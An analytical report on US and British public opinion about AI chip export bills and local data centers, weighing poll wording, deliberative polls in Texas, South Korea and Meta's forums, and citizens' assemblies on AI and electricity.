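All three bills were close to becoming law by then. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January. *Chip Security Act* (FastDemocracy, 2025) records a vote of 42 to 0 for the bill of that name in March. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill included all three, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). The House version had nothing comparable, but in early December the last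 committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to add the three bills to the final text. Congress still had to pass that text, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

AIPI's sentence on the AI OVERWATCH Act describes only part of the bill. The version introduced in the House in December would give Congress 30 days to block certain export licenses, which "oversight" describes fairly, but it would also ban some sales outright. Many of the 66% who supported the bill may want the oversight without the ban.

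Respondents didn't hear the case against the bills either. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), the writer recalls voting, as a congressman, for a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by making satellites without American parts. He argues that chip controls have already given Chinese suppliers a similar opening, and reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

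This argument probably would not have changed many answers. A week before the chip poll, AIPI asked a separate sample of 1,007 likely voters about export controls on AI software and hardware in general. The question mentioned critics' fears that controls would hurt American companies and push other countries to develop their own AI industries, but 64% still supported the controls and 16% opposed them (AI Policy Institute, *AI Toplines*, 2026). However, the question also called the buyers "adversary nations", which gives respondents a strong reason to refuse the sale whatever the critics say.

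The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) isn't neutral about the controls, which its director, Daniel Colson, called "smart" in *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026). American Compass, a conservative think tank, goes further and wants to prohibit all sales of advanced AI chips to China, but it asked a more careful question. YouGov put it to 1,000 Americans between May 1 and 5, 2026. Respondents read one argument for selling AI chips to China and one for prohibiting sales, and chose between them. They then read arguments for and against a compromise, selling chips a year or two behind the best, and could switch to it. In the end, 58% wanted to prohibit all sales, 33% would sell only the less advanced chips, and 9% would sell the best (American Compass, 2026).

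Together, 91% would keep the best chips from China. The AI OVERWATCH Act takes roughly this position, banning Blackwell chips but not the H200, which is one generation older. A majority of these respondents wanted to go further than the bill and ban all chip sales to China. But American Compass did not offer "not sure" as an answer to this question. Between 21% and 24% of AIPI's respondents chose that answer on the three bills, and a similar share here would have reduced or eliminated that majority.

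Of the same respondents, 66% wanted President Trump to seek a deal for more economic cooperation with China at his coming summit in Beijing, and 12% wanted a hard line that would separate the two economies further. Even among the respondents whom American Compass classed as the strongest China hawks, 55% preferred the deal. Support for a deal is compatible with support for a ban, since a country can trade in most goods and still withhold its chips. The 58% support for a ban is therefore not evidence of a general wish to cut ties with China.

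### Opinions on unfamiliar laws

Few of AIPI's respondents probably knew of the bills before the pollster described them. Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati tested how people answer questions about unfamiliar laws. They asked whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which the researchers had invented. The University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019) reports that a third of respondents still gave a definite opinion. Bishop called such answers "pseudo-opinions".

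The share fell to about one in ten when interviewers first explicitly offered people the chance to say they had no opinion. Other researchers got similar results with real bills that almost nobody had heard of. People offer opinions partly because they don't like to seem ignorant. They can also guess what a "Public Affairs Act" might do and give an honest opinion of the guess.

AIPI asked about real bills, explained them briefly and let people say they were not sure, so its results aren't pseudo-opinions in Bishop's sense. But respondents could judge each bill only by its description and a name like "Chip Security Act", which already sounds like a good idea. They seem to have drawn on one general attitude. In AIPI's two June polls, the share choosing security was between 60% and 71% on the three bills, on export controls in general, and on three questions that asked whether security should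 come before sales or innovation, even though these policies differ a good deal. This is fairly strong evidence that most voters would put security ahead of chip sales, but weak evidence about any one bill, because another bill with the same stated purpose would probably have done as well.

### Local data centers

American opposition to nearby data centers grew quickly in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,320 adult citizens conducted between June 16 and July 19. In that survey, 61% opposed new data centers being built near them, up from 49% in February and March. Support fell from 21% to 14%, and the remaining quarter chose neither.

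The center is part of the University of Pennsylvania and recruits its panel at random, whereas AIPI relies on people who volunteer for online surveys. *Artificial Intelligence*, the center's detailed results, also follows the 1,241 people who took part both times. Opposition among them rose by 12.5 points, so the increase did not come from a change in who answered. Many people also changed position relative to one another. The correlation between their answers in the two surveys was 0.55, and it would have been 1 if everyone had moved by the same amount. Some of this is probably real change, and some is probably because people have only begun to form opinions and their answers are not yet stable.

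General opinions about AI barely moved over those months. In the summer, 39% expected AI to harm the country over the next decade, compared with 42% in the spring, a difference within the margin of error. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) describes attitudes to AI as a critical factor, because people who think AI is bad for society oppose data centers much more. These attitudes may help explain who opposes data centers without explaining why opposition rose.

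Expected electricity prices may also help explain who objects to data centers. YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans for a Harvard poll in November 2025, before the rise that Annenberg measured. Two thirds expected a data center to raise electricity prices, and those who expected lower prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than those who expected higher prices. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), a nearby data center scored 0.51, compared with 0.37 for a petrochemical plant, 0.57 for a car factory and 0.61 for a warehouse.

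That gap fell by about half once the researchers accounted for what people expected for pollution, jobs, growth and the quality of life in their community. Expected quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), so it would be a mistake to reduce the issue to electricity bills. But "quality of life" can include noise, traffic and even jobs, and people who dislike a project for any reason will tend to say that it would make life worse. Expected quality of life and opinion of a project may therefore be connected partly because both questions measure the same judgment.

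The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) reports that 65% opposed a data center "to support artificial intelligence" in a June survey of more than 3,200 adults. The researchers then asked people who did not support one what tax rebate for every local resident would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, which would cost $240 million in a median-sized county, and 22% would accept only payments above $1 million. Respondents lose nothing by naming a high price, so these figures are a better guide to how strongly people feel than to what they would accept in a negotiation.

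### When the alternative changes

AIPI's survey of June 10 and 11 included three questions on local data centers, each a choice between two policies. When respondents chose between keeping new data centers out of their community and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% preferred to keep them out and 21% to allow them. When the data centers' AI systems would have to follow safety, security and transparency rules, with job protections such as retraining, 38% preferred to keep them out and 47% to allow them. When both options allowed data centers, 73% chose the one with rules and 6% the one without.

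The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that voters most clearly oppose data centers without rules. The 19-point drop in opposition is well outside the 4.2-point margin of error, but some of the 57% may have been giving their opinion of AI policy. In the first question, people who wanted AI regulated but had no objection to data centers themselves could express that only by choosing the ban. The guardrails also did not address water, noise or electricity bills, which are common complaints about data centers.

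For some questions, AIPI used split samples, showing different versions to different people, but its tables list no separate groups for these three. If the same people answered all three in a row, seeing the regulated option may have affected their answers. Randomly assigning each person to one version would rule out this effect.

Other sponsors also report less opposition to data centers that meet the sponsor's own preferred conditions. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a memo for the clean-energy group Climate Power, reports that voters are receptive to data centers that run on wind and solar power. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026), for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), covers 2,202 registered voters in mid-July. Of these, 58% would allow a project that disclosed its electricity use, paid for the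 electrical infrastructure it needed and went through public review, while 24% would stop it.

| Survey (2026) | What respondents could choose | Against building |
|---|---|---|
| University of Virginia, June | Favor, oppose or no opinion | 65% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Support, oppose or neither | 61% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | No local data centers, or data centers without AI rules | 57% |
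| AI Policy Institute, June | No local data centers, or data centers with AI rules | 38% |
| ARI, July | Stop a project, or allow it if it meets the conditions | 24% |
| ARI, July | A moratorium on all new data centers, or clear rules | 23% |

These surveys took place within about five weeks of each other, so changes in opinion can explain little of the range in their results. Most of it probably comes from the answer choices each survey offered. Many people who oppose a data center in the abstract seem willing to accept one on conditions, and perhaps any sensible condition would persuade some of them. The AIPI and ARI polls don't compare safeguards with each other, so they can't show which matters most. Public First did compare features by having people choose which kind of data center they would build, and reports that water use mattered most, ahead of permanent jobs.

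A question can also lead respondents directly toward an answer. In Tech Oversight's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2025), pollsters told 1,016 voters that data centers had increased energy bills, caused significant pollution and used billions in taxpayer funding without creating many jobs. They then asked about a law to make "Big Tech, not taxpayers" pay the true cost. Support for that law would reveal little about what people thought before they read these claims.

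### The British contrast

British surveys generally show less hostility, though the level of support varies. In a YouGov poll for Cavendish Consulting, 69% supported new data centers nationally and 56% supported them in their own area, according to DataCentreNews UK's *Gen Z most wary of local data centres despite UK support* (2026). Participants at an industry roundtable in September 2026 cited Public First polling in which only 36% favored building data centers and 19% were opposed. Prospect, which hosted the roundtable, reports that one speaker suggested a citizens' assembly on the subject.

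Support in the United States and Britain looks much more alike when pollsters ask the same question in both countries. Public First surveyed 15 countries about building more AI data centers, and 26% of Americans and about 30% of British voters were in favor, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans Really Don’t Want New AI Data Centers, Poll Suggests*. The two countries may differ more in opposition, which was 36% in the United States and 19% in Britain, where about half of respondents took neither side. Public First calls the heavy opposition uniquely American.

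British opinion may also rest on little knowledge. *Does Not Compute* (2026), by SEC Newgate UK, a communications consultancy that works in the sector, reports a survey of 1,507 people in March. It found that 89% knew little or nothing about data centers, including 14% who had never heard of them. The share with positive feelings rose from 35% to 61% after people read a text the firm had written, although the first figure excluded those who had never heard of data centers. Still, about four in ten would not accept more data centers in their area, even if these were essential to the country's growth.

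Jobs were the main reason for local support in the YouGov poll, but data centers create relatively few jobs directly, as Cavendish itself points out. If residents learned this from a specific planning application, some of the 56% might change their minds.

### From a goal to a design

Officials can learn from surveys like these which way people want policy to move and what they care about most. ARI's poll is the most useful on whether citizens want a say at all. It found that 77% of voters were very or somewhat concerned that data center deals go ahead without public input, "sidelining voters who deserve a say". That wording is slanted, but ARI also asked about deals negotiated "without sufficient public input", and 75% were concerned. The November 2026 ballots are a further check on such attitudes, because the votes had consequences.

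Surveys are much less useful for choosing how to carry out a policy. The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose among several ways of detecting smuggled chips, such as audits at the buyer's site or signals that verify a chip's location. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits could give a buyer time to move chips before the inspectors arrive, and that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The Semiconductor Industry Association warns that the required mechanisms are untested and may not be feasible. Nvidia has said it will require some cloud customers outside the United States to use software that can track where its processors are.

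A person choosing among these methods would need to know how reliable each is, how easily a smuggler could defeat it and what it would cost honest buyers. The 60% who supported the bill had read only that exporters would add checks and report suspicious signs. If AIPI had asked which method they preferred, many would probably have picked one, and nobody could have told informed choices from guesses.

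## Deliberative polls with before-and-after measurement

A deliberative poll tests whether people would answer differently if they knew more. Organizers have held these polls on AI products and on automated decisions about people, but the closest parallels to a poll on a chip factory or data center are polls on power plants in Texas and South Korea.

### From the first questionnaire to the second

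Eight electric utilities serving parts of Texas held deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998. Luskin, Fishkin and Plane (1999), in *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes*, describe the procedure, which had five steps:

1. Interviewers telephoned a random sample of customers, put the first questionnaire to between about 800 and 1,500 of them, and invited them to a weekend event. They offered $50 for agreeing to come and another $100 to $150 for attending and answering the second questionnaire.
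2. The organizers sent participants a briefing with the main arguments for and against each option. A committee of interested parties, including consumers, environmentalists, shareholders and the oil industry, wrote it, and all the members agreed that it was fair.
3. At the event, participants joined random groups of 12 to 20, each with a trained moderator. They discussed the options and drafted questions for the experts.
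4. Panels of experts with competing views answered those questions in front of everybody. Small groups and panels alternated.
5. Participants individually answered the first questionnaire again.

Deliberative polls are now also held online. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes events in which software moderates groups of 5 to 12 people. Each speaker gets up to 45 seconds, and the group votes on when to move to the next proposal.

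### Subtracting the controls' change

News about the subject can change people's answers, and so can the first questionnaire, if it starts them thinking. To allow for both, researchers subtract the control group's change from that of the participants:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

Meta's online forums, which Stanford researchers helped run, show why the subtraction matters. The 2022 forum, on safety in virtual reality, had 71 opinion questions, and the 2023 forum, on AI chatbots, had 44. People could answer each on a scale from 0 to 10 or choose "no opinion". The table uses Goyal and colleagues' figures for the share of "no opinion" answers.

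| Forum | Participants before | Participants after | Controls before | Controls after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7.3% | 3.3% | 9.4% | 7.6% | −2.2 points |
| 2023 | 9.2% | 5.9% | 8.3% | 8.2% | −3.2 points |

In 2022 the participants' figure fell 4.0 points, from 7.3 to 3.3, while the control group's fell 1.8 points, from 9.4 to 7.6. Subtracting the control group's change leaves a drop of 2.2 points. Without a control group, researchers would have attributed the full 4 points to the forum, although almost half of that change also occurred among people who only answered the survey twice. In 2023 the control group's answers hardly changed, so the correction made little difference. Nobody could have known beforehand whether the correction would matter in either year.

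Subtracting the controls' change from the participants' change works only if the participants would have changed as much as the controls without deliberating. Meta's forums assigned people to the two groups at random, which makes this plausible, but the analysis covers only those who completed both surveys. In 2022 the controls started with more "no opinion" answers. With over 6,000 people in each group, the gap is probably too large to be chance. Perhaps people with few opinions were more likely to drop out of the group that had to attend several sessions.

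The estimate also covers the whole event. It can't separate the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion, because the controls had neither.

### Polls on AI

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants considered predictive systems in the workplace, healthcare and housing, along with consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that develop or use such systems. The poll dealt with automated decisions about people rather than computing power.

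The size of the groups limits what such a poll can detect. If a yes-or-no question divides people about evenly, and their answers before and after have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the effect is about 9 percentage points for the national groups and 18 for the Colorado ones. Only a very large change of opinion would therefore be detectable in the Colorado groups. A county polling its residents about a data center would need about 200 participants and 200 controls to detect a shift of 10 points.

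Colorado has since replaced the law that they discussed with a lighter one that mostly requires disclosure, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The change came in May 2026, weeks before the original law was due to take effect. A poll on the details of a bill can go out of date quickly, which would also be a risk with the chip export bills in Congress.

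Meta's forums were much larger. The 2022 forum covered 32 countries and 19 languages. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in the 2023 forum, on how chatbots should interact with people. According to Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a third forum included about 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with about 1,000 controls. Stanford FSI also reports that an industry-wide forum in November 2025 asked 503 people in the United States and India how companies should develop and deploy AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf.

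Landemore wants Meta to turn its forums into a standing global institution. The forums show that organizers can run a deliberative poll in many countries and languages at once. But the participants discussed products they used or could easily imagine using, and a forum on compute thresholds would have to start with more basic explanations.

### Power plants in Texas

In the 1990s, Texas regulators required utilities to consider customers' preferences when planning future power supply. The utilities had tried public meetings, but those mostly attracted people with a lot at stake, and focus groups were too small to represent customers as a whole. Their choice resembled a decision about data centers in that the power plants were expensive, the options were technical, and all customers would share the bill.

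Participants learned a fair amount, though unevenly. Across the eight polls, the average share of factual questions they answered correctly rose by 22 percentage points. In Corpus Christi, the share who knew which agency regulates electricity rates rose from 25% to 75%, but in Shreveport, the share who knew which group of customers used the most electricity fell from 53% to 40%.

*Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) reports that over half of the customers initially wanted their utility to pursue renewable energy first. After the events, that share fell in many of the polls, while support for putting energy efficiency first rose in all eight. In Corpus Christi, the priority participants gave to new fossil fuel plants rose from 1.81 to 2.60 on a scale from 1 to 4. Luskin and colleagues think that people had become more realistic about what wind and solar power could do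 at the time, and at what cost.

Participants still supported renewable energy, and the share willing to pay something extra for it rose from 52% to 84%, although Lehr and colleagues warn that customers usually pay less than they say they would in surveys. Participants seem to have concluded that renewables were worth a modest price increase but could not supply everything. An ordinary survey that found majority support for "renewables first" would not have shown this.

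Lehr and colleagues also found that people's values, such as how much they cared about meeting everybody's basic needs, generally changed less than their choices between energy sources. This is some evidence that citizens come with goals and mainly need help with the means. But some values did change, and participants in several polls attached less importance to low prices by the end.

None of the Texas polls had a control group. Luskin and colleagues reasonably reply that no prominent news about electricity could explain the changes, but a control group would also have shown how answers change when people are asked the same questions twice. Lehr and colleagues noticed that people who had offered to pay a lot for clean energy lowered their figure, while those who had offered little raised it, and took this as a sign of learning. But in Meta's 2022 forum, the control group moved toward the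 middle almost as strongly as the participants did. Random variation in answers produces this pattern, because a person who gives an extreme answer one day is likely to give a less extreme one the next, but it can't easily explain a jump from 52% to 84%.

Luskin and colleagues also used data from the first three polls to test whether knowledge explained the changes in opinion. After allowing for starting opinions, they found that participants who knew more at the end had moved further in the same direction as the group overall on three of six subjects, including the use of a mix of energy sources. Knowledge made no clear difference on efficiency and renewables. Participants became more favorable to fossil fuel plants overall, but the better informed moved less in that direction. Learning facts therefore accounts for only some of the changes.

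The opinions seem to have lasted. More than a year after the Corpus Christi event, the utility asked participants about a wind farm that would add 25 to 50 cents to a monthly bill. Lehr and colleagues report that the participants found the plan acceptable and suggested that the company might do more.

The Texas Tribune (2013) credits the polls with persuading Pat Wood, then a state utility regulator, to take wind power seriously. In 1999 the Texas legislature required for-profit electricity sellers to get about 3% of their supply from renewable sources by 2009, and by 2003 companies had built over 1,000 MW of new capacity. It is impossible to say how much of this the polls caused. Lehr and colleagues accept that the polls were only one cause, and the National Civic League's *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas* adds that the technology was getting cheaper and that ranchers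 and oil producers expected to profit from wind.

Most of this evidence comes from people involved in the polls. Fishkin's center received fees from the trademark on the method, and two of Lehr's co-authors had helped organize the events. These ties don't justify dismissing the data, which include several results unfavorable to the method, but an independent evaluation would be more convincing.

### Two unfinished reactors in South Korea

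South Koreans had to decide what to do with a particular power plant, rather than compare types of plant as the Texas participants had. Moon Jae-in became president in May 2017 after promising to stop construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, near the city of Ulsan. They were already 28.8% complete, according to *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the ‘Public Opinion’ in South Korea* (Isozaki, 2018), and had cost 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion), according to Nuclear Engineering International. The government appointed a committee to consult the public, and the operator suspended work for three months. The operator expected the delay alone to cost about 100 billion won, or $88 million (World Nuclear News, *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*).

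VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors* reports that the committee first interviewed 20,006 people by telephone. The committee then invited 500 people, chosen at random to reflect the population. Participedia records that 478 of them came to an orientation in September. They received a 70-page sourcebook with two background chapters by the committee and one chapter by each side making its case. After a month of study, they met for three days in October. The committee surveyed opinion four times in all.

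At the end, 59.5% of the 471 people who completed the process wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% wanted to abandon them. Moon accepted the result, promised to resume construction quickly and asked those who had voted for his pledge to respect the outcome, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*.

The committee's chairman said that members had become increasingly convinced, and that many people in their 20s and 30s had changed their views, according to Jung (2017), in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*. The earlier surveys suggest a less dramatic story. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gives the share for resuming construction among those who took a side:

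| Stage | For resuming, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% |
| After presentations and study materials | 59.3% |
| After the three-day session | 59.2% |

The balance between the two sides hardly changed, but undecided people made up their minds, and Isozaki reports that most of them chose to resume construction. They must have split in roughly the same proportion as those who had already decided, unless many people switched sides in both directions. The three-day session, presumably the most expensive stage per person, did not visibly shift the balance, though it may have made people surer of their answers. These figures compare opinion before and after, without subtracting any change in a control group.

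The participants also answered a broader question about nuclear power that a ballot on the reactors would have left out. Power Magazine reports that 53.2% wanted South Korea to reduce its use of nuclear power, 35.5% wanted to keep it the same and 9.7% wanted to increase it. Since 59.5% voted to finish the reactors, at least one participant in eight must have wanted both to finish them and to reduce nuclear power in the long run. Isozaki argues that these participants did not think renewable energy could replace the reactors soon enough. Japanese news media nevertheless reported the result as a rejection of Moon's policy of phasing out nuclear power.

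Construction was far enough along that stopping would have meant writing off $1.4 billion. This probably influenced the vote, so the result is a poor guide to what the same people would have said about a new plant. An assembly or poll on a data center would have the most freedom before construction starts.

The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) criticizes the process for allowing too little time and for neglecting people who lived near the plant. The second problem is hard to avoid in a national poll because a representative sample contains very few neighbors of any one site, so the people with the most to lose have almost no effect on the result. A poll limited to the neighbors would leave out everyone else who needs the electricity. For a fab that serves a national industrial policy, a government could sample both groups and report the results separately, which would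 at least show whether they disagreed.

Some researchers hope to make deliberative polls cheaper by using AI models in place of citizens. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* tested this on the Korean case, building simulated participants from the records of real respondents and having them debate in 83 groups of six. Initial support for resuming construction ranged from 28.7% to 69.5% across simulations, compared with 57.0% for the real panel. The simulations also failed to reproduce how opinions changed, so they can't yet replace real participants.

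### Whether organizers can steer the result

Because Texas held eight polls on much the same subject, Luskin and colleagues could look for signs that the organizers' choices, such as which experts spoke, had decided the outcome. Of the 231 experts who spoke, most appeared only once and none appeared at all eight events. If persuasive speakers had decided the results, opinions should have moved in different directions at different events. In the first three polls, which asked very similar questions, no opinion shifted significantly in one direction in one poll and significantly in the opposite direction in another.

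This is good evidence against the influence of individual speakers. It is weaker evidence about the briefings, because committees with a similar mix of interests wrote all of them and could have made the same mistakes. A more direct test would be to give a randomly chosen half of the participants a different briefing and compare the results.

South Korea's solution was to have each side write its own chapter. That prevents one side from misrepresenting the other, but neither has a reason to raise facts that embarrass both. If Nvidia and supporters of a ban wrote a briefing on chip exports, for example, both might leave out the effects on researchers in countries that are neither rivals nor close allies.

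Participants also influence each other. Goyal and colleagues studied transcripts from a 2021 event where 617 participants from 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions discussed political, climate and economic reforms in 116 groups. A language model rated each statement from 0 (against the proposal) to 2 (for it). In groups where the average rating was half a point higher, opinion moved about 0.8 points further toward the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. Even people who said nothing about a proposal tended to move in the same direction as their group.

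Shifts in opinion were larger when speakers backed their support with examples or experiences. New arguments made no detectable difference. This fits the idea that people respond to reasons but doesn't prove it, because the briefing may have changed some minds before anyone spoke. The findings also suggest that results depend partly on who is in each group. All these polls used many small groups, which reduces the chance that a few forceful people will affect the overall result.

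### Who gives up a weekend

Most people invited to a deliberative poll don't attend. In Texas, interviewers reached about 43% of the people they tried, and 18% of those interviewed attended, so under 8% of the original sample took part. Some critics also doubted that the informed opinions of a few hundred people could predict the reaction of a public that hadn't attended.

Luskin and colleagues compared participants with people who answered the first questionnaire but stayed at home. The two groups showed statistically significant differences on only 6% of the policy questions, and chance alone would produce about 5%. But the participants knew more about electricity and were less satisfied with their utility, with significant differences on 29% of the factual questions and 27% of the questions about the company.

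The comparison is reassuring, but it could miss moderate differences. With about 200 participants and 950 others, a gap of less than 7 or 8 percentage points on a typical yes-or-no question would usually not be statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out the 57% whom interviewers never managed to question. People who hang up on pollsters may also be those who most distrust a utility or a technology company, and a poll about data centers would need to include them.

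Attendance improves when organizers pay participants and cover their travel and lodging, and it can be very high once people have agreed to take part. In South Korea, nearly everyone who came to the orientation stayed to the end. But the stakes there were unusually clear because the president had promised to be guided by the answer, and people have less reason to attend a company's forum on a future product.

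### Whether discussion drives people apart

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found that people become more extreme when they discuss a subject with others who agree with them. Deliberative polls try to prevent this by mixing people at random and giving them both sides' arguments. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, a paper on extending the method to more people, concludes that moderated discussion in diverse groups appears to bring opinions closer together, even on highly contested issues. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which uses deliberative polls as a standard for judging how AI models influence people, describes a narrower finding, that polarization can fall substantially on complex policy questions but not necessarily on symbolic ones that are mainly about identity.

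A review of 80 studies, which Goyal and colleagues cite, found that roughly half reported more polarization after deliberation and half reported less. The studies used different kinds of groups and different definitions of polarization, so they don't all contradict each other.

Goyal and colleagues' own data from Meta are more useful because they include controls. In the 2022 forum, participants' opinions moved further apart on 28 of 71 questions, while those of controls did so on only 2. In 2023, participants' opinions moved further apart on 4 of 44 questions and much closer together on 20, while those of controls moved further apart on 1. Deliberation can therefore increase disagreement, and how often it does so seems to depend on the subject.

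Disagreement can increase without each side becoming more extreme. The researchers checked, for every possible pair of people, whether the one who was more favorable at first was still more favorable afterwards. If each side had simply become more extreme, the order would have stayed the same. But pairs of participants switched order more often than pairs of controls on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023.

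The effect was consistent but small. In 2022, on the typical question, the order stayed the same in about 62% of pairs among participants and 65% among controls. In 2023 the figures were about 66% and 69%. Most of the reshuffling happened without any deliberation, which suggests that many people's first answers about virtual reality and chatbots were not very firm.

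## Citizens' assemblies and juries on technical subjects

No known citizens' assembly or jury has been convened on chip manufacturing, export controls or limits on computing power. The cases closest in subject concern AI, electricity or data centers. Two older processes, one on a space mission and one on climate policy, are less related in subject but involved technical choices more like those a panel on chips would face.

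An assembly's result depends heavily on who writes the question, who picks the experts, and which subjects the organizers leave out.

### Rationing electricity in Brussels

Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, describe a citizens' jury they helped organize in Brussels. The jury considered an AI system that would decide which households get electricity during a brownout, when the grid can't supply everyone in full. The system was imaginary, with no algorithm, data or plan for its use, so no pending official decision depended on the jury's answer.

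The organizers advertised online and in the street, and 100 people volunteered. A lottery weighted for demographic balance picked 20 of them. Fourteen came to the first session, 12 to the second and 9 to the third, even though the jury met at weekends and the organizers paid the jurors. The sessions were long, at eight hours each. Some jurors said they had come because they were already interested in AI or civic life. The priorities of nine people can't represent those of a region with more than a million inhabitants, though a group that size can have a good discussion.

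An outside organization that specializes in public participation ran the sessions and, in agreement with the researchers, recruited two academics as expert witnesses, a computer scientist and a legal scholar. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that they left out members of local energy-sharing groups, who could also have spoken, partly for practical reasons and partly because of their own assumptions about who counts as an expert. For a jury on a data center, the equivalent mistake would be to invite a grid engineer and a planning lawyer but nobody who lives next to an existing data center.

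The researchers also told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should ration electricity at all. Their project was about AI, so they treated that question as settled. One juror complained in a questionnaire that there was "no debate about if AI is necessary". Verhulst and Chwalisz's proposal for assemblies on data centers has the same weakness.

The jury produced seven principles. The system must:

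- guarantee everyone's primary needs
- redistribute electricity in favor of disadvantaged people
- cut nobody off before someone has validated the situation
- exclude certain discriminatory data
- collect as little data as it can while still working properly
- give access to its algorithms, in plain language, so that people can audit them
- take users' objections into account

Each principle is reasonable, but some conflict. Favoring disadvantaged households requires identifying them, which may take data about income or illness that the privacy principle would exclude. Checking the situation before cutting anyone off may be impossible if the grid operator has only minutes to act. The jurors ranked their values, but an engineer can't work out from a ranking how much privacy to give up for how much fairness.

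Pop Stefanija and Heyman find it ironic that the list looked much like the abstract principles experts usually write. They attribute this to the technology being imaginary. Jurors kept asking what data the system would use and how it would make decisions, and nobody could tell them.

In another exercise, the jurors had to choose which of two fictional households would get electricity, with only a few details about each. The task was hypothetical, but the discussion became emotional, and jurors appealed to solidarity, vulnerability and equity. The discussion ended with an implicit suggestion that some of these dilemmas might be too complex for an AI system to resolve. This comes close to answering the question the facilitators had steered them away from.

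A jury on compute thresholds could easily produce a similar list, asking for rules that are fair, safe and transparent. It would probably do better with two or three draft rules to compare, each with an estimate of which developers it would cover and what compliance would cost them.

### Assemblies on AI that included data centers

Snohomish County, Washington, asked an assembly the more practical question of how the county government should use AI itself. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and put in more than 1,000 hours of work in total, or about 25 hours each. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations with strong consensus.

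Data centers came up there only for their environmental footprint, alongside bias, transparency, accuracy and ways to make county services more efficient. But the question was a sensible choice, because a county controls how its own employees use AI and can act on the answer without waiting for a utility, a state regulator or Congress.

South Korea's first national climate assembly, a 200-member advisory body set up under the country's carbon neutrality law, has a more direct connection to computing infrastructure, at least on paper. *AI and Data Centers*, a page on Climate Assembly Wiki, an unofficial archive kept by one of the moderators, describes an agenda item on whether policy should treat AI and its data centers mainly as a climate solution or as a climate threat. The options include a cap on how many data centers can cluster around Seoul, which now has about 70% of them, and a rule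 that new ones run entirely on renewable electricity from their first day.

There is no good evidence that the members deliberated on any of this. The archive labels the item "proposed" and lists open questions "before the Assembly", but records no vote or recommendation. A general disclaimer on the page mentions the assembly's deliberations, but doesn't establish that this item reached the members.

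The material is still a useful example of how a briefing can frame a subject. It asks citizens to lean toward neither optimism nor pessimism about AI, but it advises moderators to demonstrate several policies together to teach that governance, not technology, determines AI's effect on the climate. That conclusion may be true, but it favors regulation. A member who thought that better chips would solve the problem, or that no rule could, would be arguing against the moderator.

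In Britain, the campaign group Assemble planned local assemblies on AI and data centers for late October and early November 2026, including a three-hour one in Cardiff. Nation.Cymru's *City residents to have their say on AI and data centre boom* describes several disputes nearby, including opposition to a data center on a park-and-ride site and a petition with thousands of signatures against another near Pontyclun. In *Belfast Assembly on AI and Data Centres*, Assemble opened the event to anyone who registered and promised a community charter that people could use to press politicians.

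Events like these are public meetings, despite the name. The organizers don't choose participants by lot, and residents who already object to a data center have the most reason to attend. Officials can learn from these meetings which complaints matter locally, but not how many people share them.

Assemble meant to feed the results into what it called the first national citizens' assembly on AI, later in 2026. This would be a sitting of the House of the People, a body that Assemble hopes could eventually replace the House of Lords. It is unclear whether the sitting took place. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) reported that a second sitting would meet in Liverpool in February 2026, and the House of the People's application form gave the dates as February 19 to 22. By the autumn the organizers were promising the AI assembly for later in the year. In early December House of the People's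 *The People's Charter* listed an "AI Sitting" and linked to a charter on AI, so it may have met by then. But the page gives dates, attendance and votes only for the first sitting, so no recommendation on data centers can safely be credited to the second.

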